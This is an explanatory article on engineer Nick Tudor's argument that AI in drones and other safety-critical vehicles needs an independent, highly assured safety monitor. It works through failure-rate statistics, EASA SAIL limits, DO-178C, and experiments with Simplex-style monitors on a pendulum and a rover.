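# Nick Tudor's argument that AI in safety-critical systems needs formally verified safeguards

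## Who is Nick Tudor, and what do they argue about AI?

Nick Tudor is a British engineer who works on safety-critical software, which can injure or kill people if it fails. Tudor co-founded and is chief executive of D-RisQ, a company in Malvern, England, that makes tools for formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a precise specification in every case the model covers. Tudor has argued, mostly in writing about drones, that AI should not be used in a safety-critical system unless an independent monitor can overrule it.

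The fullest account of Tudor's career accompanies Tudor's 2023 conference talk, *Automatic Software Formal Verification*. After a degree in electrical and electronic engineering, Tudor spent 20 years as an engineer officer in the Royal Air Force. Tudor earned a master's degree in software engineering in 2000 and then became senior software adviser on several military aircraft programmes, including the Joint Strike Fighter, Eurofighter, Chinook helicopter and Hawk trainer. After leaving the air force, Tudor contributed to DO-178C, the guidance document that civil aviation authorities use to judge airborne software. Tudor was also "one of the key authors" of its supplement DO-333, which covers how formal methods can count as certification evidence, according to the author's note to a 2025 article in *Safety Systems*. This is the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association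 for people who work on system safety.

According to the University of Oxford's *Automated verification and validation*, D-RisQ's core people came from a group at the defence company QinetiQ that had assessed software for the Ministry of Defence, including the Eurofighter's avionics. They set up D-RisQ in 2012 and took a licence from QinetiQ to commercialise the technology. In Easy Engineering's *Interview with D-RisQ*, from about 2022, Tudor describes a chain of tools, some then unfinished, that runs from written requirements down to the binary code on the processor.

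So Tudor sells the kind of verification that the argument calls for. The company's entry in ADS's trade directory, *D-RisQ Ltd*, advertises savings of up to 80% in time and cost against the usual "build then test" approach. A developer who accepts Tudor's argument about AI is a potential customer. This commercial interest is a reason for care with claims that rest on the company's own figures, especially the claim that verified software has become cheap. It is not a reason to reject the argument itself, because anyone can check its logic.

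### Testing, simulation and proof

Tudor's argument relies on some distinctions that engineers take for granted. *A foundation for high-assurance solutions*, a page from Galois, another company in the field, gives the example of a component that monitors a nuclear reactor's temperature and shuts the system down if the readings leave the safe range. Suppose the limit is 350 degrees and the sensor reports whole numbers.

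A **specification** is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. "Whenever a reading exceeds 350, send the shutdown signal" leaves much less room for dispute than "Shut down when it gets too hot", which is too vague to qualify because two engineers could disagree about whether a program obeys it.

**Testing** means running the real component on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the specification. An engineer might feed in readings of 349, 350 and 351 and check that only the last produces a shutdown. The engineer can then be confident about those three readings but has to infer, often with good reason, how the component handles any others.

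**Simulation** replaces part of the world with a computer model. The engineer might connect the component to a model of the reactor and make a coolant pump fail in the model, rather than break a real one, to see whether the shutdown comes in time. The result is only as accurate as the model, and each run follows a single course of events. In practice simulation and testing overlap. Bloomfield and Fletcher's (2020) collection of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, covers the two in one note and formal verification in another.

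**Formal verification** works by reasoning about the program instead of sampling its behaviour. Suppose the specification requires a signal for any reading above 350, and the program sends one whenever the reading is 351 or more. Readings are whole numbers, so any reading above 350 is at least 351, and the program always sends the signal when required. This short proof is complete, and it covers readings that no engineer ever tried. The advantage grows when a program has memory. If a sensor has 4,096 possible readings and the output depends on the last ten, there are 4,096¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁶. No laboratory could run them all, but a proof can in principle cover them together.

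The proof would still be valid if 350 were the wrong limit or the thermometer had stuck, so engineers also write a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the reactor's safety case, the proof would support the claim that the program respects the limit, laboratory tests would support a claim about the thermometer, and a physicist's analysis would justify the figure of 350. Safety cases can also cover AI. A draft leaflet from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group* introduces a guide to evidence for such cases. The guide concentrates on AI and machine learning because the group regards them as the greatest challenge for assurance.

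### The three questions

Tudor's main statement on autonomous vehicles is "On-Board Safety Monitoring for Drones", published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club in May 2025. It starts from three questions that a developer has to answer to an engineer's satisfaction and a regulator's:

- What will the vehicle do?
- Can the developer give assurance that it won't do things nobody wants it to do?
- Can the developer describe what happens when things go wrong? (Tudor insists on "when" and rules out "if".)

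Tudor thinks that most developers concentrate on what the vehicle will do and neglect the rest. People largely accept that developers can deliver the functions they advertise, "otherwise they wouldn't be in the business in the first place". Tudor cites no survey for this, so it is best taken as an impression from long experience with such projects.

The questions call for different kinds of evidence, though Tudor does not develop the point. A demonstration flight can show that a drone is able to inspect a railway line. But a string of good flights gives only indirect support for the claim that the drone will never, or almost never, behave in an unwanted way. To say what happens when things go wrong, a developer needs a specification, written in advance, of how the drone should behave with a flat battery or a lost signal as well as in normal operation.

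### The argument, step by step

Tudor does not number the steps of the argument, but in the article they run roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants drones to fly without supervision must answer all three questions.
2. A human supervisor on the ground cannot fill the gap. The design of the vehicle, its ground system and its surroundings limit what that person can do, and at some point communications will fail.
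3. The final decision about what the aircraft does must therefore rest on board. Crewed aviation already works this way: air traffic control may direct a pilot, but the pilot decides whether to comply.
4. Other users of the airspace then need assurance that the aircraft will behave as they would expect, across a very wide range of circumstances.
5. Some on-board functions come without that assurance. AI is Tudor's example.
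6. DO-178C already describes a remedy, the safety monitor: an independent function that watches another function and, in Tudor's design, replaces its output when that output would be unsafe.
7. With a monitor built to the standards of crewed aircraft, a drone can carry functions and parts that do not meet those standards themselves.
8. Developers usually consider software of that standard too expensive, but tools for formal verification can bring the cost down.

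Tudor concludes cautiously that drones "may be able to operate unsupervised" if regulators accept the approach, the software is affordable and trustworthy, and engineers can deal with the many other sources of unreliability.

The passage about communications criticizes proposals for costly ground-based systems that would act as the safety backstop for drones. Once the link drops, Tudor writes, "there is not a lot a now 'not-in-control' controller can do". Tudor illustrates this with Major Tom, the astronaut in David Bowie's song "Space Oddity", who never receives Ground Control's warning. In the interview with Easy Engineering, Tudor also objects on commercial grounds, calling the use of people to oversee autonomous vehicles "a costly and non-scalable way of doing business".

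A lost link shows only that the aircraft must be able to look after itself while the link is down. The ground could still keep its authority while the link is working, and a regulator could reasonably want both arrangements. But Tudor's argument needs only the first point. Better radios can make lost links rarer, but if an aircraft ever has to act alone, something on board must be trustworthy when it does.

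The argument also applies beyond AI. Tudor's diagram of the system labels the supervised part the "unassured function", meaning that nobody has established its correctness to the required standard. This could be a neural network or an ordinary off-the-shelf flight controller with no record of its development. The generality is a strength, because Tudor needs no theory of how neural networks go wrong. It also means that a more capable AI would not change the conclusion, though evidence good enough to move the AI out of the unassured category could.

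### A condition on AI, and what it leaves out

AI appears in only two places in Tudor's article, once in brackets as an example of "untrusted functionality" and once in a two-sentence footnote. In the footnote, Tudor grants that AI has its place but adds that "it is not in safety critical systems without a safety monitor". The reason is that civil aerospace typically allows no single point of failure, so a designer should not make an aircraft's safety depend on one component in which people can be "maybe 95% confident".

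The footnote sets a condition for using AI rather than banning it. Tudor told Easy Engineering that D-RisQ had already built "safety cages" for systems based on AI, so Tudor is unlikely to want AI kept out altogether. Tudor has also helped to design an AI component. *Robust AI Planning* (O'Halloran, Whittaker and Tudor, 2025) proposes dedicated hardware that lets a vehicle revise its plans in real time without human help. The planning uses a solver, a program that takes a description of a task and searches for a series of steps to accomplish it, rather than machine learning. The paper still places the planner "in conjunction with safety assurance", much as the footnote would require.

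Tudor would leave the neural network as it is and formally verify a separate, more conventional program instead. Other researchers are trying to prove the network itself correct. In AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), the doctoral researcher Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed describes work on verifying neural ODEs, a type of neural network that draws on differential equations. Sayed distrusts AI perception and control as much as Tudor seems to, but seeks a formal guarantee about the model's own behaviour.

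Tudor's overall recommendation can fairly be summarized as "AI needs a formally verified safeguard", but as a strict requirement the text supports only "AI needs an independent, highly assured safeguard". In the footnote, Tudor requires a monitor but does not mention formal verification, which appears later in the article as the method D-RisQ uses to develop such a monitor to aerospace standards at an affordable price.

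These texts do not go as far as the related claim that testing and simulation cannot assure AI. Daniels and Tudor (2022) come closest in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, where they object to predicting a program's failure rate from its past running. But they are writing about software in general, and they object only to this one use of test results. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Tudor (2020) similarly preferred "a reason why the software should be trusted" to a reliability figure. Neither text dismisses testing, and in slides for a Cambridge conference, *Changing the way the world thinks about software systems*, Tudor (2013) pointed out that even DO-333 "still requires some test". Tudor might well agree that the statistical objection applies with more force to AI, but these texts do not make that argument.

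### The written record

Most of Tudor's publications are about verification, with AI as a minor topic. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC* includes four papers Tudor co-wrote, on DO-178C (2014), verifying swarms of autonomous vehicles (2019), formal methods in nuclear control systems (2025) and AI planning (2025). The paper with Daniels appeared in the club's journal in 2022. The other sources are the conference talks of 2013 and 2023, posts to the mailing list, and company statements, whose authorship needs checking. For example, a remark about the focus shifting from "AI-hype" to "building trust" comes from a later Easy Engineering interview with D-RisQ that doesn't attribute the answers to any individual.

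The record on defence is thin, which is a little surprising given Tudor's career. Midlands Aerospace's *Enabling safe autonomous drone operations over critical national infrastructure*, a July 2025 company statement about drone flights over railways, lists defence among the sectors that might use such drones next. In it, Tudor praises formal methods without mentioning AI. There is even less on cars. D-RisQ counts the automotive industry among its markets, but when engineers on the mailing list debated how safe a self-driving car ought to be, Tudor (2019), in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, only pointed them to the club's guidance on autonomous systems. The D-RisQ speaker listed on the programme of CONFEST (2026), an academic conference, was Colin O'Halloran, the company's chief technology officer, whose talk was on formal methods and time to market. The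 May 2025 article extends its conclusion to drones "in air, land and sea", but its detailed reasoning is all about aircraft.

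## Why might testing and simulation not be enough?

One of Tudor's three questions is whether a developer can give assurance that a vehicle won't do anything unwanted. For the worst accidents, aviation regulators set a numerical limit so low that a test programme can hardly ever confirm that a system meets it. Tudor quotes these limits in the May 2025 article but doesn't calculate how much testing they would require. That calculation gives good reason to doubt that tests alone could be enough for AI, but it also applies to ordinary software, which complicates the argument.

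### The targets

Tudor's article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club starts with large passenger aircraft. Their designers sort failure conditions, the effects of one or more faults on the aircraft, by severity. A catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and no single failure must be able to cause it.

Drones have a different scale. European regulators use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) to give each operation a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, this score runs from I to VI, depending on the operation's risks. The same drone could therefore score low over empty moorland and higher over a town. Higher scores require more evidence. Up to SAIL III, operators mostly submit declarations, according to the *Explanatory Note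 to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. At SAIL IV the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at V and VI a type certificate, the kind of design approval that airliners have.

For catastrophic failure conditions, Tudor cites limits of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour at SAIL V and 10⁻⁸ at SAIL VI. EASA proposed these limits in *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) and kept them in the final version, issued on 11 February 2025. But it relaxed the development rigour it expects for major failure conditions, which are less severe, and Tudor's table includes that change. *Navigating UK SORA* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that the Civil Aviation Authority revised the guidance for Britain's own version of SORA with effect from 1 October 2026. Tudor notes that the authority has tended to follow EASA's policy since Brexit.

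EASA derives the limits from round numbers, as it explains in its *Comment-Response Document* on the 2024 proposal. It starts from less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. At SAIL VI, it assumes that every loss of control kills someone, so control may be lost at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour. It attributes a tenth of those losses to technical failures, which leaves 10⁻⁷, and divides that among ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gives 10⁻⁸ for each. At SAIL V, it assumes that one loss of control in ten is fatal, so the limit is ten times looser.

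Several commenters called these thresholds arbitrary and too strict compared with crewed aviation. EASA concedes that technical failures may cause more than a tenth of the losses and that it has no data to support a different share. If the true share were half, the SAIL VI limit would loosen to 5 × 10⁻⁸. That would matter a lot to a designer but would hardly help anyone trying to demonstrate the limit by flying.

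### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose that a drone suffers a certain failure at a constant average rate of *p* per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability of flying *n* hours without that failure is then e^(−*pn*). A tester who has had *n* clean hours can reason backwards: if the true rate were *p* or worse, a clean run this long would have had a probability of at most e^(−*pn*). The tester picks a small value α for that probability and solves for *n*:

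e^(−*pn*) = α, so *n* = ln(1/α) / *p*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the tester needs roughly 3/*p* hours. Here, 95% confidence means that a drone whose true rate was exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the drone has a 95% probability of being safe.

| Failure condition | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft, flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft, flying non-stop |
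|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, SAIL V or VI | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| Catastrophic, SAIL V | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic, SAIL VI | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic, large aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The times for 99% confidence are about 50% longer. The figure of 3 × 10⁹ hours in the last row also appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, in a table that Daniels and Tudor reprint in their paper on software reliability.

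The hours in the first row are easily achievable. Those in the second would take 41 years even for a fleet of 1,000 mass-produced drones, each flying two hours a day. If the fleet collects those hours in service, the public is exposed to the risk before there is evidence that the drones are safe.

The numbers also apply only if no failures occur during testing. If one occurs and the engineers leave the software unchanged, the total testing time they need rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p* hours. In practice they would want to fix the fault, which would leave them with a different program to test.

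### Updates and new surroundings

Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count of operating hours, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. A fleet of 1,000 drones in constant flight, with a software update every month, would collect about 730,000 hours on each version. If no failures occurred, those hours would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is some 40 times higher than SAIL V allows and 400 times higher than SAIL VI allows. A developer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but has to support that by analysing the change rather than by citing flight hours. This is hard for a neural network, because retraining can change its output for inputs the developer didn't mean to affect.

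A change of surroundings also weakens the evidence from past flights. Suppose a fleet of drones flies 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, enough for SAIL V, but only 1% of those hours are in fog. Those 3 × 10⁵ foggy hours support a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour in fog. If the operator moves the drones to a coast where it is foggy half the time, the old record is consistent with a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 50 times the limit, even though the software is the same. Daniels and Tudor give the example of Ariane 5, a rocket lost after its designers reused software from Ariane 4 under different flight conditions.

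They also question the step from one aircraft to a fleet. In the formula, a million copies that run for an hour each count the same as one copy that runs for a million hours, but the short runs would never reveal a fault that appears only in the second hour.

### Where statistics do work

Tudor and defenders of statistical evaluation disagree about whether software can have a failure rate at all. A program with a defect fails every time the same circumstances recur, so its failures aren't random in the way that metal fatigue is. Defenders of statistical evaluation, who mention Tudor by name in their reply, answer that the randomness lies in the inputs, since nobody knows when the combination that triggers the defect will occur. Daniels and Tudor object that the chance of success still differs from one run to the next. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run,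 which would work perfectly 65,535 times and then be certain to fail.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answered that this shows only what happens when someone ignores the method's conditions. A Bernoulli process is a series of trials, like coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes and the same chance of success whatever came before. To treat software this way, an engineer must first define a trial, including the program's starting state. If the engineer resets the memory before every trial, the counter never gets near its limit.

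Ladkin's example is the device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It starts from a known state, receives a trigger, and either sends the shutdown command or doesn't. British nuclear regulations require statistical evaluation of such systems, and the people who run them have studied the operating environment for decades. Under the IEC 61508 table, showing with 95% confidence that the device meets a target of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which a test rig running one a minute would finish in three weeks.

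Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that can't handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. They think a tester would by then have had "a high degree of confidence" in it. Ladkin doubts this, because the date is an input and the test never included a leap day. The formula supports his doubt. Taken at face value, 35,040 failure-free hours support a failure rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is far from showing that a program is correct. Ladkin does agree with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should take a figure from the standard's table without first checking that the model fits the software.

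The two camps disagree even less about the strictest targets, and neither thinks testing is enough for a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Littlewood and Ladkin, 2015) promotes statistical evaluation as an increasingly important technique, but Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". So a statistician could accept a well-designed trial as support for a claim that a drone's vision system misses a marked landing pad only once in 10,000 landings. The hard part would be to show that the test landings resembled the real ones in light, weather and clutter.

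### Why ordinary software gets approval anyway

If regulators insisted on 340,000 years of testing, no airliner could carry flight-control software. They require software to meet an assurance level under DO-178C rather than a failure rate. The levels, which run from A (the strictest) to E, set how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software. EASA's final text for SAIL V and VI requires level B for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, level C for hazardous failures, and level D for major ones.

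Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C, which states that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Level B therefore does not guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. When safety engineers calculate whether a design meets its target, they use failure rates for sensors, wiring and processors, but rely on the assurance level for the software. EASA's reason for this approach is that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can list all its states, or may take too many tests.

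Conventional software couldn't pass a 34,000-year test either, so the test-time calculation doesn't distinguish AI from it. Conventional software gets approved on evidence about how people specified, built and checked it. Much of that evidence consists of tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement. This is hard to do for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody wrote its internal numbers to satisfy a particular requirement. EASA's document for SAIL V and VI accordingly leaves out AI and machine learning.

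When commenters raised this, EASA replied that designers may still use AI, but that the document doesn't give enough guidance to show that an AI component meets the safety objectives. Designers can, however, use the document to show that the component "has no safety effect". EASA doesn't mention monitors in that reply, but an obvious way to try to show this would be to add a monitor that could always overrule the AI in time.

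The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, has the same gap, and some engineers want to fill it by extending the standard. The safety consultant Padma Iyenghar summarizes one such proposal, developed with Emil Gracic and Gregor Pawelke, in the same issue of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter as Tudor's article, though not as a reply to it. Their proposal would add three phases to the development process: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. For each phase, they list desired properties, such as robustness and the handling of uncertainty, and match them with test methods from two existing standards.

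A developer who followed Iyenghar's proposal would have much better-organized evidence than most have now, and an assessor would know what to look for. But the proposal wouldn't yield a failure rate, and the choice of properties and methods rests on expert judgement. It also covers only A and B, the two least demanding of the standard's four integrity levels. Iyenghar leaves the upper two, which usually apply to steering and braking, to future work.

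### "Maybe 95% confident"

In a footnote, Tudor asks why anyone would rely on something that "can only ever be around, maybe 95% confident". Tudor gives no source for the figure, and it could mean several things.

A figure of 95% could be a classifier's accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right. It could also be a confidence score, which a network assigns to a single output, such as 0.95 for "person". The score is informative only if about 95% of the outputs scored 0.95 are correct, which developers have to check separately. Neither number is a failure rate per hour, and neither is related to the 95% in the test-time formula, which describes the strength of the evidence.

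Suppose that a drone's camera takes ten pictures a second and its software misses a person in 5% of them. With someone always in view, that makes 1,800 misses an hour. A single miss does no harm if the camera takes another picture in time, so suppose also that the drone hits the person only after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, such a run would start about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is below the SAIL VI limit. But they won't be independent, because a person in dark clothes against a dark wall is as hard to see in the tenth picture as in the first. In the worst case, the software misses one person in twenty in every picture. Both results are compatible with 95% accuracy per picture.

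So the figure can't support the conclusion by itself, and "only ever" is too strong, because accuracy varies with the task and isn't capped at 95%. Still, even 99.99% test accuracy doesn't establish a rate near 10⁻⁷ per hour unless someone also knows how the errors cluster, and for rare conditions that requires data that testers lack.

Tudor's better reason in the footnote is that aerospace typically allows no single point of failure. EASA tells designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the result isn't catastrophic. Under that rule, a more accurate network would still need a safeguard in case it fails.

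### Searching for trouble in simulation

All the calculations above treat test hours as a random sample of normal use. A tester can do better by targeting the situations most likely to cause trouble, which simulation allows cheaply and safely. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tried this at the University of York with a simulated drone that surveys a mine. Their study wasn't a response to Tudor, but it shows what such a search can find.

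The simulator reproduces a mock mine that researchers built in a laboratory and scanned with lasers. The drone has a depth camera and software that recognizes people. The team chose five factors with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the mine is lit or totally dark, and whether a person is present. That gives 32 situations. The program picks situations at random, flies the drone through them, and records any breach of the requirements to avoid collisions and to slow down near people.

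The drone completed its mission with the lights on and nothing in the way. In total darkness, it flew a short distance, turned a corner and hit a bar. The team then planted three faults to test SCALOFT, which detected all of them. A three-second delay in detecting people meant that the drone didn't slow down. A false collision alarm every 20 seconds led to the drone hitting a wall. A looser setting for counting a waypoint as reached sent the drone off course and into a collision.

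The method caught all three faults, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the faults had been a random sample of those that matter, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the method catches more than about 37% of such faults. Proma and colleagues claim success only for "a small set of plausible faults".

The crash in the dark is enough to refute the claim that this drone avoids collisions in all conditions, at least in the simulator. An operator could respond by requiring lights or a better sensor. Passing all 32 situations would establish much less, because "obstacle on path" covers every size and position of obstacle, and the team tried a box of only one size. Testing more factors would help, but 20 factors with two values each would make over a million situations, which would take one machine about ten years to simulate at five minutes each.

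The share of situations covered also doesn't translate into a failure rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often each situation occurs in a real mine and how faithfully the simulator reproduces it. Proma (2025), in *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing*, describes plans for a measure of how evenly the tests spread across the possible situations, which the team had yet to implement or assess. A tester could use it to find gaps among the situations on the list, but not to discover a factor that nobody had thought to include, such as dust on the lens.

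## How can a safety monitor limit an AI that nobody has verified?

Testing alone can't show that an AI meets a limit like 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so Tudor would leave the AI unverified and put a safety monitor between it and the drone's controls. Engineers then have to formally verify the monitor, which is much simpler than the AI. But the drone's safety also depends on the monitor's sensors and on what happens after it intervenes.

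### What DO-178C allows

Section 2.4.3 of DO-178C describes safety monitoring as "directly monitoring a function for failures that would result in a failure condition". The monitor can be hardware, software or both. Tudor, who quotes the passage in the article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that it dates from the 1992 edition, so it can hardly have been written with modern AI in mind.

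Normally a function's assurance level depends on the worst thing it could do. Under the section, if the function has a suitable monitor, the level can depend instead on what happens if the function is lost. Suppose a drone's steering software could fly it into a town, which would be catastrophic and require level B. If a monitor catches every such command and lands the drone, the worst the software can do is end the flight early. If that counts as a major failure condition, level D is enough for the software. The monitor itself has to meet level B, detect the faults it is meant to detect, and keep working when the steering software fails.

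A neural network may not reach even level D. Its designer would then probably have to show that losing it has no safety effect, which is the route EASA leaves open for AI. Tudor writes only that DO-178C has "at least partially solved" the problem of untrusted functions.

### A drone leaving its track

Suppose that a drone is inspecting a railway at 15 metres per second and may fly up to 60 metres to either side of the line. (The numbers here are invented.) In Tudor's architecture, each command would go through four steps:

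1. Sensors report the drone's position, speed, battery charge and radio link. Tudor wants redundancy here, including in off-board sources such as GPS, because drones often use parts below the standard of crewed aviation.
2. The unassured function, in this case an AI, proposes a command, such as a sharp left turn.
3. The monitor checks whether the command is safe.
4. If it is, the command goes through to the controls. If not, the monitor sends a safe alternative.

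The check in step 3 has to trigger while the monitor's own manoeuvre can still keep the drone inside the boundary, so it can't just test whether the drone has crossed it. If the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 7.5 metres, and the designer might allow 5 metres for error in the measured position. So if the drone is heading straight for the edge, the monitor has to step in 50 metres before it. If the drone is drifting sideways at 5 metres per second, 12 metres is enough.

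Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built this kind of check into a real machine, though not as a test of Tudor's design. The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s and combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a trusted simple controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The machine was a pendulum that stands upright on the end of a rotating arm and falls unless a motor keeps correcting it. A small neural network did the balancing.

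The monitor describes the pendulum's state with four numbers, **x**: the angles of the arm and the pendulum, and how fast each is changing. From these it calculates an index, **x**ᵀP**x**, where P is a table of constants that the team derived from the pendulum's physics. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced. As long as the index is below 1, the simple controller should always be able to recover. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller. It switches back only once the index has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between controllers.

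When the team gave the pendulum a strong push, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the simple controller, which rebalanced it. This supports an important part of Tudor's case, because the switching rule needed no information about how the network worked.

However, the guarantee was incomplete, because a single bad command could in theory push the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. The team knew that the monitor should predict one step ahead, but left this out because computing time was short and the problem never arose in their experiments. The slowest of 10,000 responses from the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

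### Why blocking a command is not enough

Tudor stresses that the monitor "cannot simply block actions", because a drone that receives no new command keeps moving. At 15 metres per second, it covers the 60 metres to the edge of its corridor in four seconds. If it hovers instead, it still uses up its battery.

The right alternative depends on what else has gone wrong. Steering back to the track is sensible if the AI made a mistake, but not if the navigation system has lost the drone's position. Flying home requires enough battery charge, and landing requires clear ground. The specification has to cover all 16 combinations of being off track, a low battery, a lost link and poor navigation, including the one in which none of these occurs. Tudor admits that this takes "a considerable amount of thought" and wants a description that everyone involved can understand.

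A badly chosen override can be worse than none. Daniels and Tudor cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, even though the software worked as specified.

### How good does the monitor have to be?

A simple model, which is not Tudor's, gives a rough answer:

hazard rate = (rate of unsafe commands × fraction the monitor misses) + rate of faults that defeat both + rate of harmful interventions

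Suppose the AI issues one unsafe command every 100 hours (10⁻² per hour) and the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition at SAIL V. If nothing else goes wrong, the monitor may miss at most one in 100,000 unsafe commands (10⁻⁵). The table compares this case with two others. All figures are illustrative and per hour.

| Case | Missed commands | Faults that defeat both | Harmful interventions | Total |
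|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Monitor misses none, but shares a sensor with the AI | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor misses 1 in a million, with backup sensors and few needless interventions | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first row's requirement looks practical to test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one unsafe command in 100,000, a tester needs to see it catch about 300,000 without a miss. A simulator that produced one every ten seconds would take five weeks, whereas a single drone would have to fly for 3,400 years to demonstrate the target directly. The simulated commands would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, but a proof of the monitor's logic could cover commands that nobody thought to simulate.

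In the second row, the monitor's software is perfect, but the drone's failure rate is still 100 times its target because, once in 100,000 hours, a sensor fault gives both the AI and the monitor wrong data. A better AI or a better proof wouldn't prevent this. If the sensor places the drone 80 metres from its true position, the monitor will work correctly and still approve commands that take the drone out of the corridor.

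A second sensor would help a great deal if the two failed independently, since both would then fail in the same hour only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if even one fault in a hundred affects both, as when a jammer blocks two GPS receivers, the rate of joint failure rises to 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is all the target allows. Independence is hard to achieve in software too. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate people failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected.

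The point about the shared sensor holds regardless of who is right about software failure rates, because sensors are hardware and both sides accept failure rates for hardware.

### What if the monitor needs to recognize things?

A monitor needs only the drone's position to keep it on its track. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) use almost the same example in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They consider an AI-controlled aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft strays and conventional guidance can bring it back, so the safeguard needs no machine learning.

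It is much harder to stop a drone from hitting people, cranes or other aircraft, because the monitor needs their positions. If it gets these from the AI's own perception system, it will miss anyone the AI misses and approve a path straight through them, even if its logic is flawless. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on monitors.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how perception failed in the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was walking a bicycle, and the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle and back, and never determined where she was heading. A monitor that relied on that software for her path would have had no path to check.

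The designer could give the monitor simpler perception of its own, such as a radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can assure such a system, but it covers only some dangers, and Bloomfield and Rushby call its interventions "crude and possibly unacceptable". They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A monitor with machine-learned perception could react earlier and more smoothly, but nobody can assure it. Adding a second AI doesn't allow the designer to multiply the two failure rates, because a scene that confuses one perception system may well confuse the other.

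In the proposed layered design, an AI drives the car, a more cautious AI-based layer corrects it early, and a simple conventional guard acts as the last resort. If the driving AI took an object for a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the conventional guard would detect an unknown obstacle at close range and brake hard. The middle layer could have changed lanes well before that. The safety claim depends only on the conventional guard, and the middle layer is there to make sure the guard rarely has to act.

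This is a good answer as long as simple sensors can detect the danger in time. On the railway drone, they can do this for problems with the corridor, battery and radio link. They may also detect a large crane in time, but it is doubtful that they would detect a thin cable or a person lying where the drone is about to land.

Nesti and colleagues tried a simple guard of this kind on a four-wheeled rover. A neural network steered it along a 20-metre course through the corridors of their laboratory, using distances from a laser scanner. The monitor used the same scanner but no machine learning. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it. The team tested this in three ways:

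- They commanded the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network commanded. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

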